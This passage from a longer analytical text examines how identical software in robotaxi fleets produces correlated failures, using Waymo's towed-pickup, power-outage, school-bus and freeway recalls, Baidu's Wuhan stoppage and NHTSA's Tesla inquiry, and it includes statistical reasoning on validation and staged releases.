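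Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same fleet could detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries in about eight months. This is why Waymo's record is already strong evidence on injury crashes but not on deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded, when Google had 55 test vehicles, that companies cannot prove safety by test driving alone, and this is still true for deaths. A large fleet can gather the evidence in a reasonable time, but it does so by carrying the public before that evidence exists.

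### Why old miles lose value

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the chance of a death per mile as constant. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that this assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driving companies change both. A new release may fix one fault and introduce another, and a new city may have roads, weather or customs that the earlier miles did not include.

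Suppose Waymo replaced its software every six weeks. The present fleet would drive about 28 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, those miles alone could only show that the death rate was below 10.6 per 100 million miles, nearly ten times the human rate. If each release were a completely new system, Waymo would never drive enough miles on any of them to show that its death rate was as low as the human rate.

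In practice, most releases probably change only part of the driving, so earlier miles still count for something. A company could give them a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

useful miles = new miles + *w* × old miles.

With 28 million new miles, 270 million old ones and *w* = 0.5, the total is 163 million. Choosing *w* is difficult because a small change to the code may have a large effect on driving. In the *ContinualDrive* experiment, updates could pass two open-loop checks and still drive worse in closed loop. A company can better justify a high *w* by comparing both versions in the same closed-loop tests, but those tests cover only the situations engineers included.

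How much weight to give a mile also depends on where the cars will drive. Miles driven in Phoenix are useful evidence about an ordinary junction in Las Vegas, but much weaker evidence about snow in Denver or left-hand traffic in London. Adding all the miles together would suggest the same confidence in every city.

A fleet of 20,000 vehicles would reduce the problem, since it could drive 275 million miles in about three months. Waymo could then leave one version unchanged long enough to gather this evidence. But that would delay improvements, and any fault in the version would be in more than four times as many vehicles in the meantime.

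### What copying does not save

Each new release, vehicle model and city needs some validation of its own. Waymo conducts a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, and it still tests new vehicle models with a specialist on board and opens new cities to employees first. If *P* is the number of cities and *L* the average cost of preparing one, a more complete formula is

cost per vehicle = (*F* + *PL*)/*N* + *c*.

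This makes the number of vehicles in each city important. If preparing a city costs $20 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cost per car is $400,000 with 50 cars there and $40,000 with 500. A company that spreads its fleet thinly over many cities gains less from copying than one that runs the same number of vehicles in a few.

Permission to drive is also local. Copying a policy to cars in a new place does not give them permission to drive there, though the regulator may accept evidence from elsewhere. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban did not apply to cars running the same software in other states, but Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

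A map is easy to copy to many cars but expensive to make, because someone has to survey each city. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had the changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). A correction to a map of Austin can reach every car there, but it doesn't help cars in Denver. Someone also has to keep each city's map current as the streets change.

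Remote assistance adds a cost that grows with the fleet. Assuming, again for illustration, that one agent on duty could support 40 vehicles, 4,488 vehicles would need about 112 agents at any time and perhaps 500 employees to cover every hour of the week. As the policy improves, cars need help less often per mile, so the company may need fewer people per car. But it cannot staff for average demand alone, because cars that run the same policy may all need help at the same moment.

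## The same fault in many vehicles at once: a towed pickup and a power cut

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. They ran copies of the same software, so the second car was likely to make the same error as the first.

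### Two collisions with one pickup

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight in a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and the second car hit the pickup while the pickup was still in more than one lane. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7013* lists a speed of 35 mph for a Waymo collision with a towed pickup in Phoenix that month. But the vehicles were moving in the same direction, so the contacts were light. Waymo (2024) reported two months later that nobody was hurt and neither car had passengers.

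A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck. This pickup faced backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the back. They were turned to one side and kept pushing the pickup out of line, so it travelled at a constant slant. Waymo blames this "persistent orientation mismatch" for the wrong prediction, but does not disclose what its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the lane. The recall filing gives no cause, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned component or a hand-written rule was at fault.

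The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A software fault is in every vehicle that runs the software, whereas a bad batch of bolts may affect only a few of the cars in a recall. Waymo gave the same estimate for 672 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and for 1,212 vehicles in a recall filed with NHTSA in May 2025.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

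Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of making a mistake in a certain kind of situation. If two drivers err independently, the chance that both make the mistake is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they are identical copies of a policy in identical conditions, the chance is still 10%, because the second copy does whatever the first one did. Every copy fails in the same one out of ten versions of the scene, such as those with a certain angle or light.

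Real cases lie between these extremes. If *p* is the chance of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between the two drivers' mistakes, then

chance that both fail = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the chance that both cars fail is 0.091. If the first car fails, the chance that the second also fails is 0.091/0.1, or 91%, compared with 10% for independent drivers.

Copying does not change the average number of mistakes. If 1,000 vehicles meet the situation and each has a one in ten chance of failing, 100 fail on average, whether the drivers are independent or copies. With independent drivers, the number would nearly always be between 70 and 130. With perfect copies in identical conditions, all 1,000 would fail one time in ten, and none would fail otherwise. This difference matters most when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a city can work around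 one stopped car on each of 100 days more easily than 100 stopped cars in one evening.

Cars running the same software never meet exactly the same conditions. One car may approach from another lane, at another speed or behind a van that hides part of the scene. Its cameras take pictures at slightly different moments, and its sensors may be dirtier or aligned a little differently. Some of its software may use random numbers, and the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the last digits of a result. These differences matter when a decision is close. If the software requires half a metre of clearance to pass and predicts 0.49 metres in one car and 0.51 in another, only the second will go ahead. But if the software wrongly predicts an empty lane, changing the prediction by a few centimetres won't correct the error.

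The Phoenix collisions are consistent with a high correlation between the cars' errors, but we can't estimate it from them because Waymo's filing does not report how many of its other cars met the tow truck without hitting the pickup. Human drivers' errors aren't fully independent either, since the same low sun or patch of ice can affect many drivers.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Two years later, a behaviour shared by Waymo's cars caused trouble across San Francisco. A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car first sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution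 during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. It detected the first dark signals at about noon, and for some hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above the normal number and answers took longer, so some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back. It doesn't explain why requests surged five hours after the first signals failed, though nightfall and Saturday evening traffic are possible reasons.

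Delays build up when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 agents are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, for a total of 40. At 30 requests a minute, most cars wait a few seconds, which is harmless. At 50 a minute, only a quarter above capacity, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes there are 200 cars in the queue, and the next one will block a traffic lane for five minutes while it waits.

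Stopped cars can also make the queue worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a car that is stuck behind another robotaxi doesn't get either one moving, so the agents need to help the cars in the right order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Before Waymo explained the cause, Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the agents' advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog.

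Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. That leaves up to 64 stops after which someone may have had to fetch the car.

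SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Another stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a street leading to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The hotline had already failed to produce an effective response during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call five times.

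The two accounts differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city also recorded a Waymo car in the way of firefighters at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and that most of the extra emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

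### A precaution that depended on other cars

Requesting confirmation is a sensible rule for one car, because the wait is short and a mistake at a dark junction could injure someone. But the rule is safe only if an agent is free, which depends on how many other cars are requesting it. Engineers would not have found this problem by repeatedly testing one car at one dark signal. They would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the agents, the hotline and the crews that collect stranded vehicles.

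Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right about the number of agents and the late decision to suspend the service. But the cars were programmed to request remote assistance, and Waymo's remedy included changing that behaviour. The weak point in the system was the connection between the cars and the staff.

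A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith argues that Level 3 might therefore be the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not. Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

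Waymo responded by adding an internal alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that the cars there need less confirmation. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". He also described a system for making more agents available when demand rises. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that city supervisors were not reassured and that one questioned the company's reliance on operators in the Philippines.

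Marking a region should prevent the same queue from forming, but it also makes all the cars there depend on the mark. If the mark is wrong, or police are directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, many cars may proceed with too little caution. The blackout mark also doesn't help in a different emergency, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and cuts communications.

Some wider problems remain unresolved. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. The city also wants to know where each car stopped and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. The state commission asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions and received it in May 2026 (CPUC,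 2026).

### Stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

A similar stoppage hit Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, on 31 March 2026. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of affected cars at 100 or more, and police blamed a "system failure", as The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, and some were inside for nearly two hours, local media reported. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's driverless fleet in Wuhan at more than 1,000 cars, so the stoppage affected roughly a tenth of it.

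The stoppage is well documented, but Baidu had still not published its cause when the cars returned to some outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions, though police found no injuries.

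If the news account is correct, the driving policy may have been working normally. The cars shared a network service, and its failure would have stopped them even if each had learned to drive separately. Stopping is often safest when one car on a quiet street meets a situation it can't handle, but not when dozens of cars are on a city's ring roads. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require cars to rely on their own systems when the connection or remote assistance fails. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences in the meantime.

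### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A shared weakness can also cause crashes that are months and hundreds of miles apart. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that this step is required before the agency can seek a recall, but it is not a finding that a defect exists.

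Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. The defect NHTSA suspects is that it sometimes does neither. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency asked Tesla for more data on nine crashes and for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

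The 3.2 million Teslas have different computers and software versions, so they don't all run the same policy. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes also requires the distance driven, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

Tesla's system also differs from a robotaxi in that a human driver must supervise it. If the software misses a hazard one time in ten and the driver independently misses it one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred. But glare that blinds a camera may also dazzle the driver, and a driver who gets no warning has less reason to look harder. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was struggling or that they had to intervene. They may therefore have been more likely to miss a hazard when the software missed it too, which would make supervision a weaker safeguard than the one-in-a-hundred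 figure suggests.

### One repair for every copy

Fleet-wide updates partly make up for shared faults, because they can correct every vehicle far faster than anyone could retrain as many human drivers. Waymo began installing its correction for the towed pickup on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 vehicles by 12 January.

The value of a quick repair depends on how often the fault causes trouble. If a fleet meets the situation *r* times a day, fails each time with probability *p*, and needs *D* days to install a repair, the expected number of further failures before the repair is finished is *rpD*. Waymo's last update came 32 days after the collisions. Over 32 days, a fleet that always fails in the situation would have about 0.09 further failures if it met the situation once a year, and 32 if it met it once a day, or somewhat fewer because some cars get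 the repair early.

Fixing a fault quickly is little help when the failures all happen in one evening. By the time Waymo could change how its cars behaved at dark signals, the ambulance had already been delayed. Companies have to find such faults beforehand or notice the first signs within minutes. In Phoenix, several minutes passed between the two collisions, so a temporary warning about the tow truck might have prevented the second, but Waymo doesn't mention one in its filing.

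A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault into every car. The school bus recall filing with NHTSA describes how a feature meant to keep cars from impeding buses could lead the cars to drive past a stopped bus.

### Trying a new version on a few cars first

In a staged release, a company installs new software in a small part of the fleet, watches for problems, and then extends it to the rest. Suppose Waymo tried a version on 5% of its 4,488 vehicles for a week. At 150 miles a day each, these 224 vehicles would drive about 235,000 miles. If a new fault causes one failure every *M* miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − *e*^(−235,000/*M*).

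| Average distance between failures | Chance that the trial reveals the fault | Time between failures in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 90% | 3.6 hours |
| 1 million miles | 21% | 1.5 days |
| 10 million miles | 2.3% | 15 days |

The trial would catch most common faults and miss most rare ones. A longer or larger trial would catch more, but if the new version repairs a dangerous fault, the rest of the fleet would drive with that fault for longer.

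Even a long trial could miss a fault like the one in San Francisco. If 5% of the 829 cars had sent confirmation requests at dark signals, about 40 cars would have shared the agents, who might have answered all of them promptly. The behaviour would then have passed every stage before the last. To catch or prevent this kind of fault, a company has to simulate the full fleet or limit how many cars may depend on the same staff or servers at once.

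### Would different policies help?

A company could also make its cars less alike. Suppose half the fleet runs policy A and half runs policy B. Each policy fails in 10% of situations of a certain kind, and their failures are independent. Compared with running one of these policies on every car, the chance of the whole fleet failing drops from 10% to 1%, but the chance of at least half of it failing rises from 10% to 19%. The average number of failures stays the same. Variety therefore replaces some total failures with twice as many partial ones, so it helps only if a total failure is more than twice as bad as a partial one.

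It is also expensive, because the company must train, test and repair two policies. Evidence about each policy's safety accumulates half as fast. Waymo's fleet would need about 26 months, instead of 13, to drive 275 million miles on each policy. If the tests show that A is safer than B, keeping B on the road would put people at extra risk. Two policies trained on the same recordings will probably share many weaknesses, so their failures would not be independent.

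Running different driving policies in different cars might have prevented the second collision with the pickup. It would have helped little in San Francisco if all the cars had asked the same agents for confirmation, or in Wuhan if they had all relied on the same servers. Backup connections, spare staff and a way for each car to clear the road by itself would probably have helped more in those two cities.

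Using different programs within each car looks more promising than using different programs in different cars. A separately designed program could check whether anything solid is in the car's path, using direct distance measurements instead of the main system's predictions. In Phoenix, such a check might have detected that the pickup was still in the lane. It would sometimes brake for harmless objects, and every car would have the same false alarms. But the company would still have only one main policy to train, and each car would have some protection from that policy's mistakes.

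## School buses in Austin: a repair sent to every vehicle

In November 2025, Waymo finished installing new software meant to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

### From one video to 25 incidents

When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. On an undivided road in Texas, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the lights stop flashing and the sign folds back.

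In September 2025, an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car, which had no safety driver, came out of a side street on the bus's right and at first stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

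NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October with only this incident on file. It thought others were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. School districts had recorded more. Atlanta's public schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin Independent School District counted 19 from the start of its school year in August to 20 November. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

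Austin may have found more incidents partly because it has better records. All 519 of its buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. A district without cameras would probably miss most violations.

### How two rules came into conflict

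Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus that is displaying its signals and not holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped, or was stopping, could drive on too early because the software classified it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.

The features for keeping out of the way already existed, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle.

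A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and *q* its estimate of the chance that the bus's signals are active. If the planner gives the same penalty to blocking a priority vehicle as to passing a bus with active signals, the car moves off when *p* is greater than *q*. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the car stays stopped. If a new prediction method raises *p* to 0.95 in the same scene, the car drives past the bus, although the planner's rule and *q* are unchanged.

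Waymo doesn't disclose whether its software weighs the two aims this way, or which parts of the software are learned. Either way, engineers who tested only the new predictions might have seen an improvement. To find the fault, they would have had to run the whole system in closed loop with a stopped school bus.

The repair ranks staying still for the bus above getting out of the way. In the example, the car would now wait whenever the signals were active, however high *p* was. But the repair works only if the software recognises that the signals are active, and reordering the two rules does not improve that recognition.

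The defect also explains only some of the incidents. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin and Atlanta had counted 25 incidents by 20 November. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. But the Atlanta reports go back to May, before the August release, so the earliest must have had a different cause. The repair also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo does not describe.

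### The repair came before the recall

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

According to School Transportation News, Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. By 20 November, the district had recorded five more violations and concluded that the updates were not working. For most of that period, many cars had not yet received the repair, so the violations are weak evidence that it failed and better evidence that Waymo told the district too early that the problem was solved.

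The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, when children were using the buses. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept its cars running. On 2 December, its safety board reviewed the problem and how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to file a recall.

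The recall report, dated 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall was the formal record of the November update, though news reports and the district sometimes mention the two as if they were separate attempts to fix the cars.

The district's demand would have prevented the violations whatever their cause, by taking Waymo's cars off Austin's streets for about eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. But some passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Whether children would have been safer depends on whether Waymo's cars or human drivers pass stopped buses more often.

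After the repair, Austin recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video of the 19 December violation, in which a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed the street in front of it. By mid-January, the district had recorded 24 violations in total.

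The rate seems to have fallen after the repair. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). At that rate, we would expect about nine violations in the roughly six school weeks between the end of the repair and mid-January. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about 5%. The right count may be five, because the district issued another citation by 1 December for an incident whose date is unclear, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 12%. The repair probably helped, but it did not stop the violations.

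### Two cars and seven buses in a car park

In early December, the district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo the use of his buses and a car park. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff did everything Waymo asked.

Waymo described the session as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", so the aim was apparently to help the software recognise the signals. Recordings of several makes of bus could do that. But the defect in the recall report was in deciding when to move, which depended on what the software predicted other vehicles would do. A parked bus has no passengers to collect further along the road, and an open lot has no queue of traffic or fire engine trying to get through. Unless the staff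 staged such traffic, the software was unlikely to classify the car as being in the way.

Even recognition may be harder on the road. A bus may be two lanes away and partly hidden by a lorry, with the sun low behind it. Its lights and stop arm may change while the car is approaching, perhaps at 35 mph. If most of the recordings showed a bus in full view with its signals already on, those recordings would leave out the change the software has to notice. This would be a distribution shift even with the same buses, because the surroundings and timing differ.

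Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the session. In January, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the cars that passed buses in December were probably running software developed without the recordings. Those violations therefore don't show that the recordings were useless. Waymo could measure the recordings' value by training one version of its software with them and one without, and comparing the two at ordinary bus stops.

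### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The violation on 12 January 2026 followed a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent, who said the bus had no active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the empty car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 am and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of the road.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it, and a fourth passed while the Waymo car waited for the agent's answer. When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them with human drivers.

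The November repair would not have helped if the software accepted the agent's answer, because the rule about staying stopped applies only to a bus with active signals. Retraining the driving policy would not correct the agent's mistake either. Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, the software sends agents questions about 2% of them, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those questions. The fleet would then pass one bus a week illegally, even if the driving policy never made a mistake.

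Waymo could reduce such errors by requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus. The car would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but a school bus usually stops for less than two minutes. A better driving policy would also help, since a car that recognised the bus's signals with confidence would not need the second agent's agreement.

Six weeks earlier, in the first item of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and how the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed.

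The NTSB opened its own investigation later in January, as CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The investigation also covers the other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No".

### The recall query of November 2026

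On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to investigate whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. It had identified a "large number" of reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and most of these incidents happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

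NHTSA's notice does not give the total number of incidents, but earlier counts suggest a minimum. Nearly all of the 25 incidents in Austin and Atlanta happened before the repair was complete. If NHTSA included them, then for a majority of incidents to have come after the repair, there must have been roughly 25 or more later ones. Austin had recorded only four or five of these by mid-January, so the rest must have happened later or elsewhere, or come from other sources, such as Waymo's own records. NHTSA's request to Waymo also defined incidents broadly, including passing a bus just as it begins to extend its stop arm.

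Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that period was also much longer, so the repair may still have had an effect. Austin's schools were open for about 13 weeks between August and the end of the repair, and for roughly 35 weeks between then and the opening of the query. Even if the number of incidents per week had halved, there would have been about a third more incidents after the repair than before it. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time, and more people were looking for violations.

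The later incidents show that the repair did not remove the behaviour. They may have had causes that Waymo had not identified in October, such as a failure to recognise the signals or a wrong answer from an agent. The repair may also have failed in some of the situations it was meant for. These explanations call for different remedies, but the public counts are not enough to tell which explanation applies.

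### Waymo's defence

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In January he told CBS News that the cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States, and that none of the events in question involved a collision. The recall report adds that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses.

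That last point is a good reason to think that an illegal pass by a Waymo car is less dangerous than one by a driver who has not noticed the bus. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because few passes are known. About 30 had been reported in Austin and Atlanta by January. Even with no collisions in 30 passes, the chance of a collision could be almost 10% per pass, the upper 95% confidence limit. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 or so recordings from Austin. Waymo also cites its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but that rate covers all its driving and may not apply to the few seconds when children cross in front of a bus.

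Waymo made its strongest claim after NHTSA opened the query, when it said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period covers about 20 school weeks. At the rate Austin recorded in December and January, we would expect around 13 citations in that time, so chance is very unlikely to explain why there were none. If the district was still checking its footage in the same way, Waymo's cars must have become much better at stopping for buses in Austin or met far fewer of them.

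This claim and NHTSA's finding could both be true, because the November repair may have been inadequate and later updates may have solved most of the problem. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo wants to discuss further how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software, which companies can keep updating. Waymo has a point, since NHTSA is judging a remedy from 2025 while the cars presumably run newer software. But a company that files a recall is telling the public that it has dealt with a particular danger, and NHTSA has good reason to check whether that was true at the time.

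### Violations per encounter

By mid-January, Austin had issued 24 citations to Waymo and more than 7,000 to all vehicles, so Waymo's share was about one in 290. Its cars did better than the average driver if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and worse if they made up less. The share is uncertain because School Transportation News appears to give the 7,000 as a figure for a whole year. Over half a year, the total would be nearer 3,500, and Waymo's share would be about one in 146.

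The "thousands" of encounters that Peña mentions are spread across the whole country, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers in Austin. If each of the district's 519 buses makes 30 stops a day and two vehicles have to wait at each stop, there are about 5.4 million encounters over 175 school days, and 7,000 violations would be a human rate of about one in 780. Before the repair, Waymo's cars committed 1.5 violations a week. That is one in 200 encounters if they met 300 stopped buses a week in Austin, which is much worse than the human rate, but one in 2,000 if they met 3,000, which is much better. The numbers of stops and waiting vehicles are guesses, so even the human rate could easily be half or double this estimate.

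The district's police also compare Waymo with human drivers. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24. The comparison is unfair in one way, because Waymo's citations are spread over many cars that are on the road for much of the day. Each car probably meets more buses than an ordinary commuter does, so it has more chances to offend again. But the cars all run copies of the same policy, so their habits are closer to those of one driver than of hundreds.

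Settling the comparison between Waymo and human drivers would require each group's number of illegal passes divided by its number of encounters with a stopped bus whose signals are out, on the same streets and at the same hours. In December 2025, NHTSA requested the number of times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply Waymo's denominator. The district could estimate the denominator for human drivers by sampling its camera footage and counting the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't. To judge the repair, NHTSA would also need Waymo's rate for each software version, including the one the cars ran before the August release.

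## Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads: failures that returned

Waymo restricted its driverless cars' use of freeways three times in 2026, in April, May and November, each time after cars had driven into areas closed for roadworks. It changed its procedures after the first incidents and updated the software in every vehicle after the second, but cars entered closed lanes again. A repair sent to every vehicle also failed to end the problem with school buses. The filings describe the freeway repair in more detail, so it is easier to see what that repair may have left out.

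### From the first public rides to the June recall

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Police1 reported that passengers could travel 45 miles on US Route 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport. Freeways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, so ordinary driving on them is simpler than on city streets, but a car has less time to respond to unusual situations. A car travelling at 65 mph that recognises a lane closure 100 metres ahead has about 3.4 seconds before reaching it, compared with about nine seconds at 25 mph.

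The first recorded failures happened in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. The report does not give the restriction's extent or end date.

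On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that entered a construction zone that month, recalled signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. He said the car sped up. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying the trouble started near where several lanes merged.

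Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to file recall 26E035. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, all capable of driving on freeways without a person at the wheel.

### Two faults that look the same from outside

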